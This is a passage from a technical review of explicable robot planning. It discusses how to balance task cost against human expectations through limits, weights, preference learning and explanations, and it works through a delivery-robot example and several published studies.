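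The second simulation, *PointButton*, allows a fairer comparison. The agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles and can press two buttons on the way. It earns points for reaching the goal and pressing buttons, and loses points when it moves away from the goal. The user expects it to press both buttons first and sees nothing wrong with moving away from the goal to do so. All the agents had the same kind of safety constraint and learned with constrained policy optimization:

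| Agent | Treatment of the task | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Task return at least d₀ = 0 | Pressed the nearer button |
| No floor | None | Pressed both buttons |
| Weighted sum | λ = 3 | Pressed the nearer button, with random deviations |

The safety limit d₁ was 2.5. The weighted-sum agent earned a lower task return than the agent with the floor, which Hanni and colleagues attribute to the lack of a constraint on efficiency. The floor prevented the unnecessary trip to the second button, but Hanni and colleagues report only one value of λ, so a different weight might have done as well. The weighted-sum agent's random deviations also suggest that it had not learned its own objective well.

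In the third test, a robot arm passed cups to a person setting a table. The person expected the cup close to him, but a glass stood in the way. The task-only arm put the cup down next to the glass, and the expectation-only arm knocked the glass over. With a weighted sum, the arm picked up the glass, moved it out of the way and delivered the cup to the expected place. With the floor, it gently pushed the glass aside, which took less movement.

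Hanni and colleagues credit the floor with this greater efficiency, but the explanation is incomplete. If the person finds both ways of doing the task equally acceptable, a weighted sum already leads to the more efficient one. A floor does not, because efficiency gains above the minimum don't count. Either the surrogate reward was higher for picking up the glass, or the search using the weighted sum had not found the best policy, and the published description does not make clear which.

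### The weight inside a limit

A performance limit does not always avoid a weight. Often it leaves the calculation of the weight to the program. To minimise the distance with a ceiling of B on the cost, a standard technique is to minimise

distance + ν × (cost − B)

where the multiplier ν is zero or positive. B is fixed, so it does not affect which plan has the lowest total. What remains is the weighted sum as Hanni and Zhang write it, with the weight on the cost, so for a positive ν

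λ = 1/ν

The same relation holds for a floor on return. In the update formula above, the agent follows g + ν₀b₀, the explicability direction plus ν₀ times the task direction. A weighted sum would have it follow b₀ + λg, which points the same way if λ = 1/ν₀. Safe Explicable Policy Search therefore recalculates a trade-off weight at every step. When the task return is well above the floor, ν₀ is zero, which corresponds to an infinitely large λ. When the floor constrains the update, ν₀ becomes positive and the agent again takes the task direction into account.

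The multiplier is also the amount by which the distance would fall if the designer raised the ceiling by one minute. If ν = 0.1, the last minute removed only a tenth of a unit of distance, so the implied λ is 10 minutes per unit. If 10 minutes seems too much for one unit, the ceiling is too high.

However, no multiplier yields the mixed route for the delivery robot with a 15-minute ceiling. If some multiplier ν did, the weight λ = 1/ν would select that route in the weighted sum, but no λ does. Limits and weights correspond fully only if the robot may choose its route at random.

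### Averages and single trips

Suppose the ceiling of 15 minutes applies to the average trip, and the robot takes the direct corridor with probability p and the detour otherwise. Its average cost is 10 + 8p and its average distance is 8 − 7p. The highest p within the ceiling is 0.625, the earlier mix of five direct trips in eight. This gives an average distance of 3.625, which is below the mixed route's 5. The robot therefore has no reason to take the mixed route if it can choose at random, and the compromise that the ceiling had selected is again left out.

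The multiplier now exists. Each additional minute removes 7/8 of a unit of distance on average, so ν = 7/8 and λ = 8/7, the switching point of the weighted sum. Both values are the same for any ceiling between 10 and 18 minutes. At λ = 8/7, the detour and the direct corridor have equal sums, so the ceiling, rather than the weight, determines how often the robot should take each.

As in this example, solutions to constrained problems usually involve policies with random choices, according to *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012). In its experiments, such policies sometimes made the agent wander and explore inefficiently, so the researchers removed the randomness. Safe Explicable Planning avoids the problem by considering only policies that always take the same action in the same state. Safe Explicable Policy Search can produce policies with random choices, and its limits apply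 to averages.

An average may mean little to someone who sees a single trip. The person waiting at the desk has a 62.5 per cent chance of waiting 18 minutes, although the designer set a ceiling of 15. The supervisor sees the almost fully expected route on some trips and the detour on others, but never a distance of 3.625. If she stops the robot whenever the distance exceeds 6, she will stop it on three trips out of eight, whereas she would never stop a robot that takes the mixed route.

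Calling such an average a limit could make matters worse. *U-Define* (2026) examined how people use hard and soft constraints when a language model plans for them. Users saw hard constraints as non-negotiable, so their satisfaction and their opinion of the system's performance fell more sharply when it broke a hard constraint than when it broke a soft one. The study did not concern explicable planning, but a person who hears that deliveries take at most 15 minutes would probably understand that as a promise about each delivery.

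If a company pays for the robot's total working time, the limit should apply to the average. To protect each person who waits, it has to apply to each trip. A ceiling of 15 minutes on every trip rules out the direct corridor, so the mixed route is again the most expected of those left. Where outcomes are uncertain, the designer could require, for example, that 95 per cent of trips stay below the ceiling. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that constrained policy optimization guarantees only averages and that single runs may violate a stricter limit. They suggest adding *shielding*, which checks the agent's actions and blocks unsafe ones.

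### Whether a limit is easier to set

Hanni and colleagues consider d₀ more intuitive than λ because it states how far from optimal the agent may be. This is true of a ceiling in minutes, since a manager who has never heard of expectation distance can say how late a parcel may arrive. Choosing λ means deciding how many minutes an unexpected action is worth, which hardly anyone can do without looking at examples.

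The advantage shrinks when the limit is in reward points. Hanni and colleagues interpret d₀ = 0 in PointButton as allowing the agent to move away from the goal as long as its average return stays above zero. The agent's other rewards determine how far it may move. If the designer added 10 points for reaching the goal and left d₀ at 0, the agent could lose 10 more points by moving away and still meet the limit.

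A percentage has the same weakness. With 100 points per delivery, δ = 0.94 excluded the direct corridor. With 1,000 points, the three routes return 990, 985 and 982, and the floor is about 931, so all three pass, although neither the routes nor the delays have changed. The formula fails if the robot only loses points for time and earns none for a delivery. The detour then returns −10, and δ = 0.94 requires at least −9.4, which even the optimal policy cannot reach. Allowing a fixed loss, such as 5 minutes more than the fastest route, avoids both problems.

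A percentage or a fixed loss also requires the designer to know the best possible return. In one of their planning tests, Hanni and colleagues set δ to 0.957 (90/94) to accept a return of 90 when the best was 94. Choosing 90 still required judging which behaviour was acceptable, and they leave a more systematic way to choose the bound to future work. In reinforcement learning, the best return is unknown at the start, so the designer may first have to train an agent on the task alone. An absolute minimum return avoids this but does not carry over between errands. For example, a 15-minute time limit is generous for a trip next door but impossible to meet when a parcel has to cross the whole site.

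Several limits can also conflict. Suppose deliveries may take at most 12 minutes, but a safety rule forbids the detour because it passes a loading bay, so no route is left. A weighted sum would still produce a plan, possibly a bad one, but with limits the designer can at least see that the requirements can't all be met. A robot that discovers the conflict halfway through a delivery must still act, however. Hanni and colleagues propose lowering the minimum task return in such cases, which they describe as challenging. It requires deciding how much performance to give up for safety, which is again a trade-off between two aims.

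Whether engineers set limits better than weights is an open question. The team supports its claim with the argument about meaning and the experiments above, which compare behaviour under settings the researchers chose. A direct test would give engineers the same task and ask some to choose a limit and others a weight. It would then measure how many attempts they needed and how well the resulting behaviour matched what they wanted, including in buildings they had not used for tuning.

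## Learning the weight from people's choices

Most people can say which of two routes they prefer, though few could choose a value for λ. If the supervisor knowingly picks the direct corridor although it takes 8 minutes longer than the detour, familiar behaviour is probably worth at least 8 minutes to her. A program can estimate her λ from a series of such choices.

A short search, which included work from 2025 and 2026, found no studies that learn λ in this way. Researchers in explicable planning have learned what people expect, and researchers in *preference learning* have learned what people want from robots in general. The methods for estimating λ therefore have to come from preference learning. The calculations for the delivery robot show how these methods would apply, but not how well they would work with real people.

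### What people expected and what they would rather have

In explicable policy search, Gong and Zhang ask which of two clips is more expected. Suppose the supervisor answers that question about the detour, with a distance of 8, and the direct corridor, with a distance of 1. A logistic choice model gives

probability of naming the direct corridor = σ(κ × (8 − 1)) = σ(7κ)

The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and κ measures how reliably she notices a difference in distance. The formula contains neither the minutes nor λ, so these answers, like ratings of oddness, cannot determine λ. Gong and Zhang could therefore learn people's expectations but still had to set λ by hand.

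To estimate λ, the designer has to make the person choose between familiarity and time: "The direct corridor takes 18 minutes and the detour takes 10. Which would you rather have?" The question must include the times, because otherwise the person will use their own idea of how long each route takes.

Stating the times also teaches her about the robot. Once she knows that the detour is 8 minutes faster, she may start to expect it and no longer feel the surprise that λ is supposed to weight. The designer could instead describe the surprise in general terms, and ask whether she would accept a parcel 8 minutes later to avoid watching the robot take a route she can't explain. That wouldn't change her mental model, but she may be bad at predicting how much such a route would bother her.

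### What one choice is worth

Assume for now that she knows the times and that the distances are still 8 and 1. The weighted sum is 10 + 8λ for the detour and 18 + λ for the direct corridor, so the direct corridor is better by 7λ − 8. The logistic model then gives

probability of choosing the direct corridor = σ(β(7λ − 8))

where β measures how consistently she picks the route with the lower sum. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and with a very large β she almost never picks the worse route.

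Suppose λ is either 0.5 or 2, both equally likely at first, and β = 0.5. If λ is 2, she chooses the direct corridor with a probability of σ(3), or about 0.953. If λ is 0.5, the probability is σ(−2.25), or about 0.095. When she does choose the direct corridor, Bayes' rule gives

belief in λ = 2 after the choice = (0.5 × 0.953) / (0.5 × 0.953 + 0.5 × 0.095) ≈ 0.91

Had she chosen the detour, the belief in λ = 0.5 would have risen to about 0.95.

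One answer is very informative here because λ has only two possible values and they predict opposite choices. If λ could take any value, choosing the direct corridor would be evidence against values well below 8/7 but would barely help distinguish 2 from 5, since both make that choice very likely. The conclusion also depends on the starting belief. If 80 per cent of the people in the building have a λ of 0.5 and the rest have a λ of 2, the same choice raises the probability that λ = 2 from 0.20 to only 0.71.

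### Telling a high weight from a consistent person

The calculation took β as known. If it is unknown, no number of answers about this one pair of routes can determine λ. Suppose she chooses the direct corridor 73 per cent of the time, which means that β(7λ − 8) = 1. Many combinations satisfy this equation, and three of them are shown here with their predictions for another errand, on which the familiar route takes 6 more minutes and removes 4 units of distance:

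| λ | β | Chooses direct corridor over detour | Chooses familiar route on the other errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.29 | 1 | 73% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 73% | 58% |

On one errand, a person with a moderate λ who chooses carefully can look the same as a person with a high λ who chooses carelessly. The other errand helps distinguish them because its ratio of minutes to distance is 6/4 instead of 8/7. An errand with 16 extra minutes and 14 fewer units of distance would not help, because its ratio is also 8/7 and all three people would choose the familiar route 88 per cent of the time.

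This solution assumes that β is the same for both errands. *Improving through Interaction* (2026), on teaching robots through rankings, warns that people give noisier feedback when they find the teaching process hard to follow. If the questions about one errand are more confusing, the difference in consistency could be mistaken for information about λ.

People may also attend to one aspect of a choice more than another. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, give every feature of the robot's behaviour its own β, which is zero if the person ignores that feature. With β_D for distance and β_C for cost, the supervisor chooses the direct corridor with a probability of

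σ(7β_Dλ − 8β_C)

Here λ appears only in the product β_Dλ, so the choices of someone who pays half as much attention to the minutes as to the route look like those of someone whose λ is twice as high. Asking about more errands does not distinguish the two, whatever the errands' ratios.

Merker and colleagues tell people which features to focus on, then interpret their answers as if they had ignored the other features. In a user study, this guidance significantly improved what the robot learned about people's preferences. The robots carried objects such as knives and coffee cups and learned how to behave around people and obstacles, so the study did not involve expectations. To learn λ, the robot would have to direct attention equally to the minutes and the route. If the supervisor ignored the minutes, she would favour the direct corridor at any positive λ.

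### Choosing the next pair of routes

People soon tire of answering questions, so the program should ask the most informative ones. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to do this when learning what people prefer in tasks that are hard to demonstrate, such as aggressive driving manoeuvres. The program keeps a probability for every possible set of reward weights, constructs two trajectories that the car could drive, and asks the person which she prefers. It then updates the probabilities and constructs the next pair. In driving tests, the program learned the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or did not construct their own trajectories.

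The method carries over to λ because the weighted sum of cost and distance is a reward with two weights, and λ is the ratio between them. However, the program needs pairs with suitable ratios of minutes to distance. The delivery robot's three routes form only three pairs, in which the preferred route switches at λ = 0.75, 1.14 and 1.67, so the program would need to ask about other errands to fill in the gaps.

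Sadigh and colleagues pick the question that removes the most "volume" from the set of possible weights. Each answer scales down the probability of every weight according to how badly that weight predicted the answer, and the volume removed is the sum of these reductions. *APReL* (2021), a paper on a software library for preference learning, reports that later researchers found this rule ill-posed and identified cases where it fails.

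The delivery example shows how the rule can fail. With λ equally likely to be 0.5 or 2 and β = 0.5, asking about the direct corridor and the detour removes at least 48 per cent of the volume, whichever route she picks. Asking about two identical routes removes 50 per cent, because she has to guess, and each route has a probability of one half under both values of λ. The rule therefore selects the question about identical routes, even though her answer gives no information about λ.

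Most newer methods use *information gain* instead, which is how much an answer reduces uncertainty about the weights on average. Learning for certain which of two equally likely values is correct would be worth 1 bit. In the same example, the four possible questions are worth:

| Pair of routes | Information gain |
|---|---|
| Detour or direct corridor | 0.63 bits |
| Mixed route or direct corridor | 0.26 bits |
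| Detour or mixed route | 0.18 bits |
| Two identical routes | 0 bits |

The program would ask about the detour and the direct corridor, where the predictions from the two values of λ differ most. If β is also unknown, the program can measure uncertainty about λ and β together. It will then favour a pair with a different ratio once repeating the first question adds little information. Finding the best series of questions is NP-hard, according to *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), so programs usually choose the best next question each time.

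*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two rules in simulations and with people, in tasks that included driving and a physical robot. Volume removal produced several pairs that people could not tell apart. Information gain led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on, and faster learning. This is good evidence for using information gain to learn preferences. Learning λ is harder because the program needs the expectation distance of both routes before it can choose a question. If the learned distance is wrong, the program may ask about the wrong pair and will misread the answer.

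### Answers based on a false belief

People with false beliefs about the robot may give misleading answers. Suppose the designer asks which route the supervisor prefers without giving the times. She believes the direct corridor takes 5 minutes and the detour 10, so she considers the direct corridor both faster and more familiar. Even if her λ is only 0.5, she chooses it with probability σ(0.5 × (3.5 + 5)), or about 0.99. If a program calculates her choice probabilities from the true times, its probability for λ = 2 rises to 0.91, as before. If it uses the times she believes, that probability rises only from 0.500 to 0.504, because she would almost certainly choose the direct corridor with either value of λ.

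More answers of this kind make the estimate of λ worse. She misjudges the difference between the routes by 13 minutes, and the program attributes those minutes to the 7 units of distance. With β known, the estimate settles 13/7, or about 1.86, above the true value.

In explicable planning, this error will tend to make λ look too high. Researchers often define the expected plan as the best one in the human's mental model, so the person already believes it is efficient. She sees little or no trade-off between efficiency and her expectations, even when the robot faces one. A robot that learns λ from her uninformed choices will therefore usually give up more performance than she would want if she knew the facts.

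Gong and Zhang (2020) show in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* that a person's false beliefs about a robot can reverse the preferences it learns from her. They study general preference learning and infer a reward for the task, not λ. In one of their simulations, a robot moves around a grid of 49 cells with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. The simulated person believes that the action "up" moves the robot down and that "down" moves it up, so she rates "down" highly when she wants the robot to go to the top. Methods that assumed she understood the robot learned rewards opposite to the true ones.

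This is an extreme misunderstanding, and milder ones may cause smaller errors. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulated people who underestimated how often an agent would move in an unintended direction. The error in the inferred reward was small when this false belief changed their behaviour only a little. The error in λ likewise depends less on how wrong the supervisor is than on whether her mistake changes her choices. If she is wrong by 13 minutes about a route that never appears in the questions, her λ is unaffected.

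### Learning the beliefs together with the preferences

Gong and Zhang respond to the problem by inferring what the person wants and what she believes at the same time. Their method, which they call GeReL, assumes that she works out the best behaviour according to her own preferences and beliefs, and then rates the robot by how well it matches:

predicted rating = highest possible rating × (π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₙ|sₙ))^(1/n)

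Here π(a|s) is the probability of the robot's action under the behaviour she has in mind. The program starts with one range of possible reward weights and another of possible beliefs about where each action leads. It repeatedly draws samples from both, compares the ratings they predict with the real ones, and shifts both ranges towards the samples that predicted better.

In the grid simulation with "up" and "down" reversed, the distance between the learned and true rewards was 12.2 with this method and 26.7 with a version that assumed correct beliefs. In another simulation, where all four directions were wrong, the distances were 12.6 and 24.0. Joint learning removed about half of the error and recovered the right pattern of rewards. However, the ratings came from simulated people who judged the robot by their own rewards and beliefs, much as the method assumes. Real people may rate a robot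 differently.

The team also tested the method with a robot that fetches coffee, sometimes in the rain. The robot can use an umbrella to stay dry but may then spill the coffee. One group of participants saw a humanoid robot and the other saw a robot on wheels. Each group had 12 valid participants. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the risk of spilling at 3.58 for the humanoid and 2.92 for the wheeled robot (p = 0.047), although the researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet, with ratings of 3.67 for the humanoid and 2.83 for the wheeled robot (p = 0.027).

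From participants' ratings of seven demonstrations, joint learning correctly inferred that people cared more about keeping the humanoid dry. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred the opposite. This supports the claim that false beliefs can reverse a learned preference outside a simulation. However, the groups were small, and the reversal is in a comparison between them, so it doesn't show that the method would infer an individual's preferences correctly. The only check on participants' preferences was a single question.

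Gong and Zhang acknowledge that several combinations of preferences and beliefs can explain the same ratings, and that learning both makes this problem worse. The supervisor's choice of the direct corridor fits a high λ with correct times and a low λ with false times equally well. Their method chooses a combination partly based on its initial assumptions, so it can assign high confidence to a wrong one if those assumptions don't suit the person.

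More information about her beliefs would help. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) first learn how a person thinks the controls work, then use this to correct the rewards inferred from her demonstrations. In their simulations, the inferred rewards were accurate only with this correction. For the delivery robot, the designer could ask the supervisor how long she thinks each route takes. The designer could also estimate λ from errands that avoid the slow corridor, since her beliefs about those errands are more likely to be right.

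Gong's dissertation extends joint learning to comparisons between clips and to simulated tasks with continuous movement, including landing a spacecraft. The learned behaviour came close to that of an agent given the true reward, but the people were again simulated. Gong concedes that learning two models makes the approach impractical for some real problems, and suggests starting from a crowdsourced model of common false beliefs.

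By 2021, the team had changed its approach to explicable planning. Its workshop paper, *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, warns that biased feedback can lead an agent away from what its designers intended, but combines beliefs and rewards in the surrogate reward instead of learning them separately. This is reasonable for learning expectations, because the robot needs to know what the supervisor expects even when she is wrong. It does not help with λ, because her mistake about the corridor should affect the expectation distance but not how many minutes she would give up.

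### Different people and different interests

Even if everyone understands the robot, people can have different values of λ, and a single value fitted to their pooled choices may not describe any of them. Suppose half the supervisors have λ = 0.5 and the other half λ = 2, all with β = 0.5. Overall, they choose the direct corridor over the detour about 52 per cent of the time. On the errand where the familiar route takes 6 more minutes, they choose that route about 43 per cent of the time. A program that assumes a single typical person would infer λ ≈ 1.2 and β ≈ 0.25. It would treat the supervisors as half as consistent as they are and send the robot down the direct corridor for all of them, although half would clearly prefer the detour.

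If each supervisor has her own robot, the program can start from the range of values in the group and update it with her own choices. She could also set λ herself. *PECAN* (2024) describes an interface on which users click on points and watch the driving style for each until they find the one they want. This took significantly less time than a method that infers the style from users' choices. The study did not test expectations, but a direct control seems well suited to λ, which is only one number. The supervisor could move a slider and see the route and the delivery time change. However, she would learn about the corridor from the times she saw, as she would from any question that states them.

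When a robot serves several people, it is unclear whose choices should count. The supervisor may choose a high λ because the delay doesn't affect her, while the person waiting at the desk may prefer one close to zero. Both could be consistent and well informed, so asking them more questions would not make their answers agree.

Designers also influence the weight. Gong and Zhang give the example of a self-driving car that learns from its owner's feedback but must still meet standard requirements for safety and comfort. They accept that such a system will sometimes override what the user wants, and suggest that it explain why when it does.

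The supervisor and the person at the desk can share the decision if her choices determine λ and he sets a maximum delivery time. If her λ is 2 and he will wait at most 16 minutes, the direct corridor is too slow. The mixed route has a weighted sum of 25 and the detour 26, so the robot takes the mixed route.

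## Changing what people expect, by explanation or by action

The methods so far treat the supervisor's expectations as fixed, so the delivery robot can reduce its expectation distance only by taking longer to deliver. But her expectations can change if the robot tells her about the speed limit, or if she learns from watching it that it avoids the corridor. Either way, the robot gives up less task performance. The designer then also has to weigh the time and attention that explaining takes.

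### Choosing a plan and an explanation together

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning*, describe MEGA, a planner that chooses a plan together with an explanation of it. An explanation here is a list of corrections to the human's mental model. Each correction adds one fact that the person is missing or removes one that is false. MEGA considers only combinations in which the plan is optimal in the corrected model, so no expectation distance remains once the person has heard the explanation. Among these combinations it minimises

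number of facts explained + α × extra cost

The extra cost is the plan's cost minus the cost of the agent's optimal plan. Dividing the objective by α gives extra cost + (1/α) × number of facts, so 1/α is the extra task cost the robot will accept to avoid explaining one fact. This differs from λ, which weights the oddness that remains, because MEGA leaves no oddness to weight.

Suppose the speed limit adds 7 minutes to the first half of the direct corridor and 6 minutes to the second half, and the supervisor knows about neither. The mixed route uses only the first half. Leaving out the stop for recalibration, the robot's options are:

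| What the robot tells her | Her times for direct, mixed, detour | Route she then expects | Extra minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5, 8, 10 | Direct | 8 |
| Limit in the second half | 11, 8, 10 | Mixed | 5 |
| Limit in the first half | 12, 15, 10 | Detour | 0 |
| Both limits | 18, 15, 10 | Detour | 0 |

The four options score 8α, 1 + 5α, 1 and 2. If α is below 1/8, the lowest score is 8α, so the robot says nothing and takes the slow route she expects. If α is above 1/8, it explains one fact and takes the detour. Raising α gives minutes more weight relative to facts, which shifts the robot from slower, more expected plans to explanations.

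The robot doesn't need to mention the second half of the corridor, because the first correction already makes the detour her fastest route. If the robot also had to explain the recalibration stop, the direct corridor would require one fact as well, and the detour would be the better plan at every positive α.

Chakraborti's team demonstrated a similar case with a physical robot on a search-and-rescue task. The human commander expected the robot to take a route that was impossible because a passage was blocked. At a low α, the robot cleared rubble from another passage and explained one fact, since even the plan closest to the commander's expectations required that explanation. At a higher α, it took its own best route and explained three facts.

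### How MEGA searches

Ordinary planners search through plans, whereas MEGA searches through versions of the human's mental model:

1. Start with the human's mental model and an empty explanation.
2. Find the optimal plan in the current model and score it, together with the explanation that led to this model.
3. If that plan is also optimal for the agent, stop and return the combination with the best score so far.
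4. Otherwise create new models that each correct one more fact, and continue with whichever untried model has the shortest explanation.

The search can safely stop at step 3 because it has already tried the shorter explanations, and a longer one cannot improve on an extra cost of zero. The order of the search doesn't depend on α, so a designer can run it once and compare the results for many values of α without planning again.

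Chakraborti and colleagues state that setting α to the number of differences between the two models guarantees the agent's optimal plan. The guarantee holds only if any two plans with different costs differ by at least one unit. The supervisor's model of the delivery robot differs from the robot's own model in two ways, so α = 2. With cost in minutes, this value selects the detour. With cost in hours, the direct corridor scores 2 × 8/60, or 0.27, against 1 for the detour and its explanation, so the robot takes the corridor. The right value of α, like that of λ, therefore depends on the unit of cost.

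The method is slow because each model in the search is a separate planning problem. The team tested a faster version that checks only the first optimal plan it finds in each model. This version can overlook a plan that would have worked, and Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge in their textbook that its explanations may be longer than necessary.

### The rover and the bartender

The team varied α in two simulated settings. In the first, a Mars rover has received an upgrade that lets it carry several samples at once. A Martian who has been spying on the rover has an older, overcautious model of it, and believes it must collect soil and rock and send data about both before it can take a picture. In one mission, the rover needs one action to take the picture at the site, but the Martian expects six. Justifying the rover's own plan can require up to six facts.

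In the second setting, a two-handed robot bartender can pour and shake drinks with both hands full, but its customers believe it needs a free hand. The robot can pick up the glass and the shaker at the start and keep holding them, but to match expectations it has to put things down and pick them up again.

As expected, in both settings plan cost fell and explanations grew longer as α rose, until the explanation was the shortest one that justifies the agent's optimal plan. The rover reached this point at α = 1. We can infer little about other robots from that value, since it depends on the costs of the rover's actions. The results show that the planner carries out the trade-off, but not which trade-off people would want, because no people took part.

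With two differences between the models, explanations contained at most two facts and planning took 1 to 45 seconds. With ten differences, explanations contained three to six facts and planning took 53 seconds to 93 minutes. The robot can do this work before anyone asks for an explanation, but 93 minutes is a long time to plan a task as simple as getting a drink.

### The search-and-rescue study

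To see how people respond, the team had 27 participants play the commander of a search-and-rescue robot. Each participant saw 12 maps that might be out of date, with the robot's route drawn on them, and had to judge whether the route was optimal. If unsure, participants could request an explanation, which appeared as corrections to their map. Some routes were optimal for the robot, some were optimal on the participant's map, and some were "balanced" plans in between. On average, the plans had these costs and explanations:

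| Plan | Facts explained | Plan cost |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's optimal plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced plan | 1 | 8.5 |
| Fully expected plan | None | 16 |

MEGA's formula gives these averages scores of 2.5, 1 + 3α and 10.5α. The balanced plan has the lowest score when α is between about 0.13 and 0.5, where explaining one fewer fact is worth between 2 and 7.5 units of task cost. This range is only a rough guide because the averages come from different sets of problems.

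Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was optimal on their own map, and roughly 75 to 80 per cent of the time when it was not. Expected plans thus seem to make people ask for explanations less often, as the researchers had predicted. Balanced plans did not have this effect, which makes sense because a balanced plan looks just as odd as the robot's optimal plan until the person hears the explanation. The advantage of a balanced plan is that it needs a shorter explanation.

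The numbers behind this comparison are small and somewhat unclear. The published paper bases it on 54 responses to two maps, of which 13 concerned expected plans and 12 concerned balanced ones. With only 12 responses, the rate would change by 17 percentage points if two people had answered differently, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between balanced and optimal plans. An earlier version, *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017), gives 40 expected and 25 balanced plans. The published paper also reports 382 responses in total, although 27 people with 12 maps each could give only 324.

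The scoring may have encouraged participants to ask for explanations. A correct judgement earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20 and asking for an explanation lost 5. For someone who was going to answer anyway, asking raised the expected score if it increased the chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points. The researchers also told participants, falsely, that some plans might be impossible and that approving one would lose them 400 points. They attribute the requests for explanations of expected plans to caution that the game encouraged and to the difficulty of finding the best route on a map.

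Participants fell roughly into two groups, one of which asked for explanations much more often than the other. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest using such data to fit α to each person. However, α depends on how much extra task cost a person would want the robot to accept to spare her an explanation, and a request shows only that she would give up 5 points to get one.

### Putting a price on each message

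*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) treats each explanation as an action that the planner can add to the plan, with a penalty in the same unit as the penalty for driving. The planner tracks the real state, what the person believes about that state, and what she believes the robot's actions do. It allows an action only if the robot can perform it and the person believes the robot can.

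Another search-and-rescue example shows how the cost of each message affects the robot's plan. Ordinary actions cost 10, going through a door costs 20 and clearing rubble costs 50. The commander wrongly believes that one passage on the robot's best route is blocked, that another passage near the goal is clear, and that a certain door is locked. If each message costs 1, the robot takes its best route and corrects the commander's beliefs about both passages. If each message costs 100, it goes through the door instead and tells the commander only that the passage near the goal is blocked.

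With these action costs, the best route costs 80 and the door route costs 100, before counting messages. The best route needs two messages and the door route needs one, so the planner switches to the door route once a message costs more than 20. A message cost of 100 is well above that threshold, and any other value above 20 would have produced the same route.

The door route needs only one message because the commander can see the door open, which tells him that it was unlocked. MEGA cannot account for such side effects, so it would count the unlocked door as another fact to explain, even though the robot is about to demonstrate it.

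In a third version, the team no longer required the plan to be optimal in the commander's corrected model and instead penalized it if it wasn't. The robot again took the door route but no longer explained the blocked passage. The commander might find the route odd, but preventing that would have counted against the plan more than the penalty did.

With that change, λ returns to the formula. The textbook by Sreedharan and colleagues gives the general form as a sum of plan cost, communication cost and a penalty for remaining inexplicability, each with its own weight. Dividing by the weight on plan cost leaves two numbers to choose:

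plan cost + μ × number of messages + λ × remaining expectation distance

Here μ is the task cost the robot will accept to avoid one message. Suppose μ is 12 minutes for the delivery robot and one message makes the detour fully expected. The direct corridor has a distance of 1 again, because of the unexplained recalibration stop:

| Option | Sum at λ = 0.5 | Sum at λ = 2 | Sum at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
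| Detour without a message | 14 | 26 | 50 |
| Direct corridor | 18.5 | 20 | 23 |
| Detour with a message | 22 | 22 | 22 |

As λ rises, the robot first takes the detour without explaining it, then switches to the direct corridor, and above λ = 4 returns to the detour and explains it. A higher λ therefore doesn't always make the robot conform more. If each message adds only 5 minutes, the explained detour has a sum of 15 and the robot never takes the direct corridor.

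The message cost μ also limits how much performance the robot can lose. If one message makes the robot's optimal plan fully expected, that plan's total is the optimal cost plus μ, and the robot will not choose a plan with a higher total. Its loss is therefore at most μ, however large λ is. A designer who is unsure about λ but knows that a message takes about a minute can worry much less about setting λ too high.

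For the stricter version, which allows no remaining oddness, Sreedharan and colleagues prove a related guarantee. The robot keeps to its optimal plan if the penalties for all possible messages add up to no more than the gap between the optimal plan and the next best one. For the delivery robot, that gap is 5 minutes and there are two possible messages, so a penalty of 2.5 minutes each is certainly low enough. The guarantee is conservative, because one message is enough to justify the detour and the robot would explain it at any penalty below 8 minutes.

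The new formulation also makes planning faster in most cases. On 75 versions of standard planning problems, it solved 39 within the time limit, compared with 22 for the fast version of MEGA. MEGA did slightly better in only one of the five domains, where the models had fewer differences. Sreedharan and colleagues did not test the new planner with people and rely on earlier studies to show that the kinds of behaviour it produces are useful.

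### Letting behaviour change the expectation

Opening the door corrected the commander's belief as a side effect of getting to the goal. Hanni and Zhang build a planning method, active explicable planning, on such effects. In their example, a robot collects four valuables from a burning building. Its supervisor expects the shortest tour, but heat can damage the robot, so it avoids a long corridor near the fire. After seeing this, she may conclude that it avoids fire in general. She would then be puzzled if it later crossed a short hot passage, as its optimal plan does. The active plan avoids the short passage too, which makes it slightly worse than the optimal plan but consistent with the impression the robot has given her.

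The planner starts with a list of possible mental models. If there are k facts about which the person might be wrong, there are 2ᵏ models, and the planner assigns each a probability. As in the Bayesian account, cheaper plans are more likely in each model, but here plans above a cost limit do not count. The probability of an action is then the share of likely plans from the current state that begin with it. The score of a whole plan is the average over its T steps:

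score = (1/T) × the sum over steps t and models M of b(M) × P(action t | M)

Here b(M) is the person's belief in model M at that step. After each action, the planner predicts how her belief will change, most simply by applying Bayes' rule to the probability of each model. Hanni and Zhang add an intermediate stage, in which the person forms a temporary idea of which models fit the latest action and then uses it to revise her earlier belief.

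Suppose the supervisor initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the corridor has a speed limit. Without a limit, she gives the robot a 10 per cent chance of turning away from the corridor, and with a limit, 90 per cent. Once it has turned away, she gives it a 50 per cent chance of continuing at each step if there is no limit, since it might still turn back, and 95 per cent if there is one. With Bayes' rule, the first three steps of the detour look like this:

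| Step | Her belief in the limit beforehand | Probability she gives the step |
|---|---|---|
| Turns away | 10% | 0.18 |
| Continues | 50% | 0.73 |
| Continues | 66% | 0.79 |

The average is 0.57. It would have been 0.42 if her belief had stayed at 10 per cent. With mirrored probabilities, the direct corridor scores 0.90 if her belief changes and 0.88 if it doesn't.

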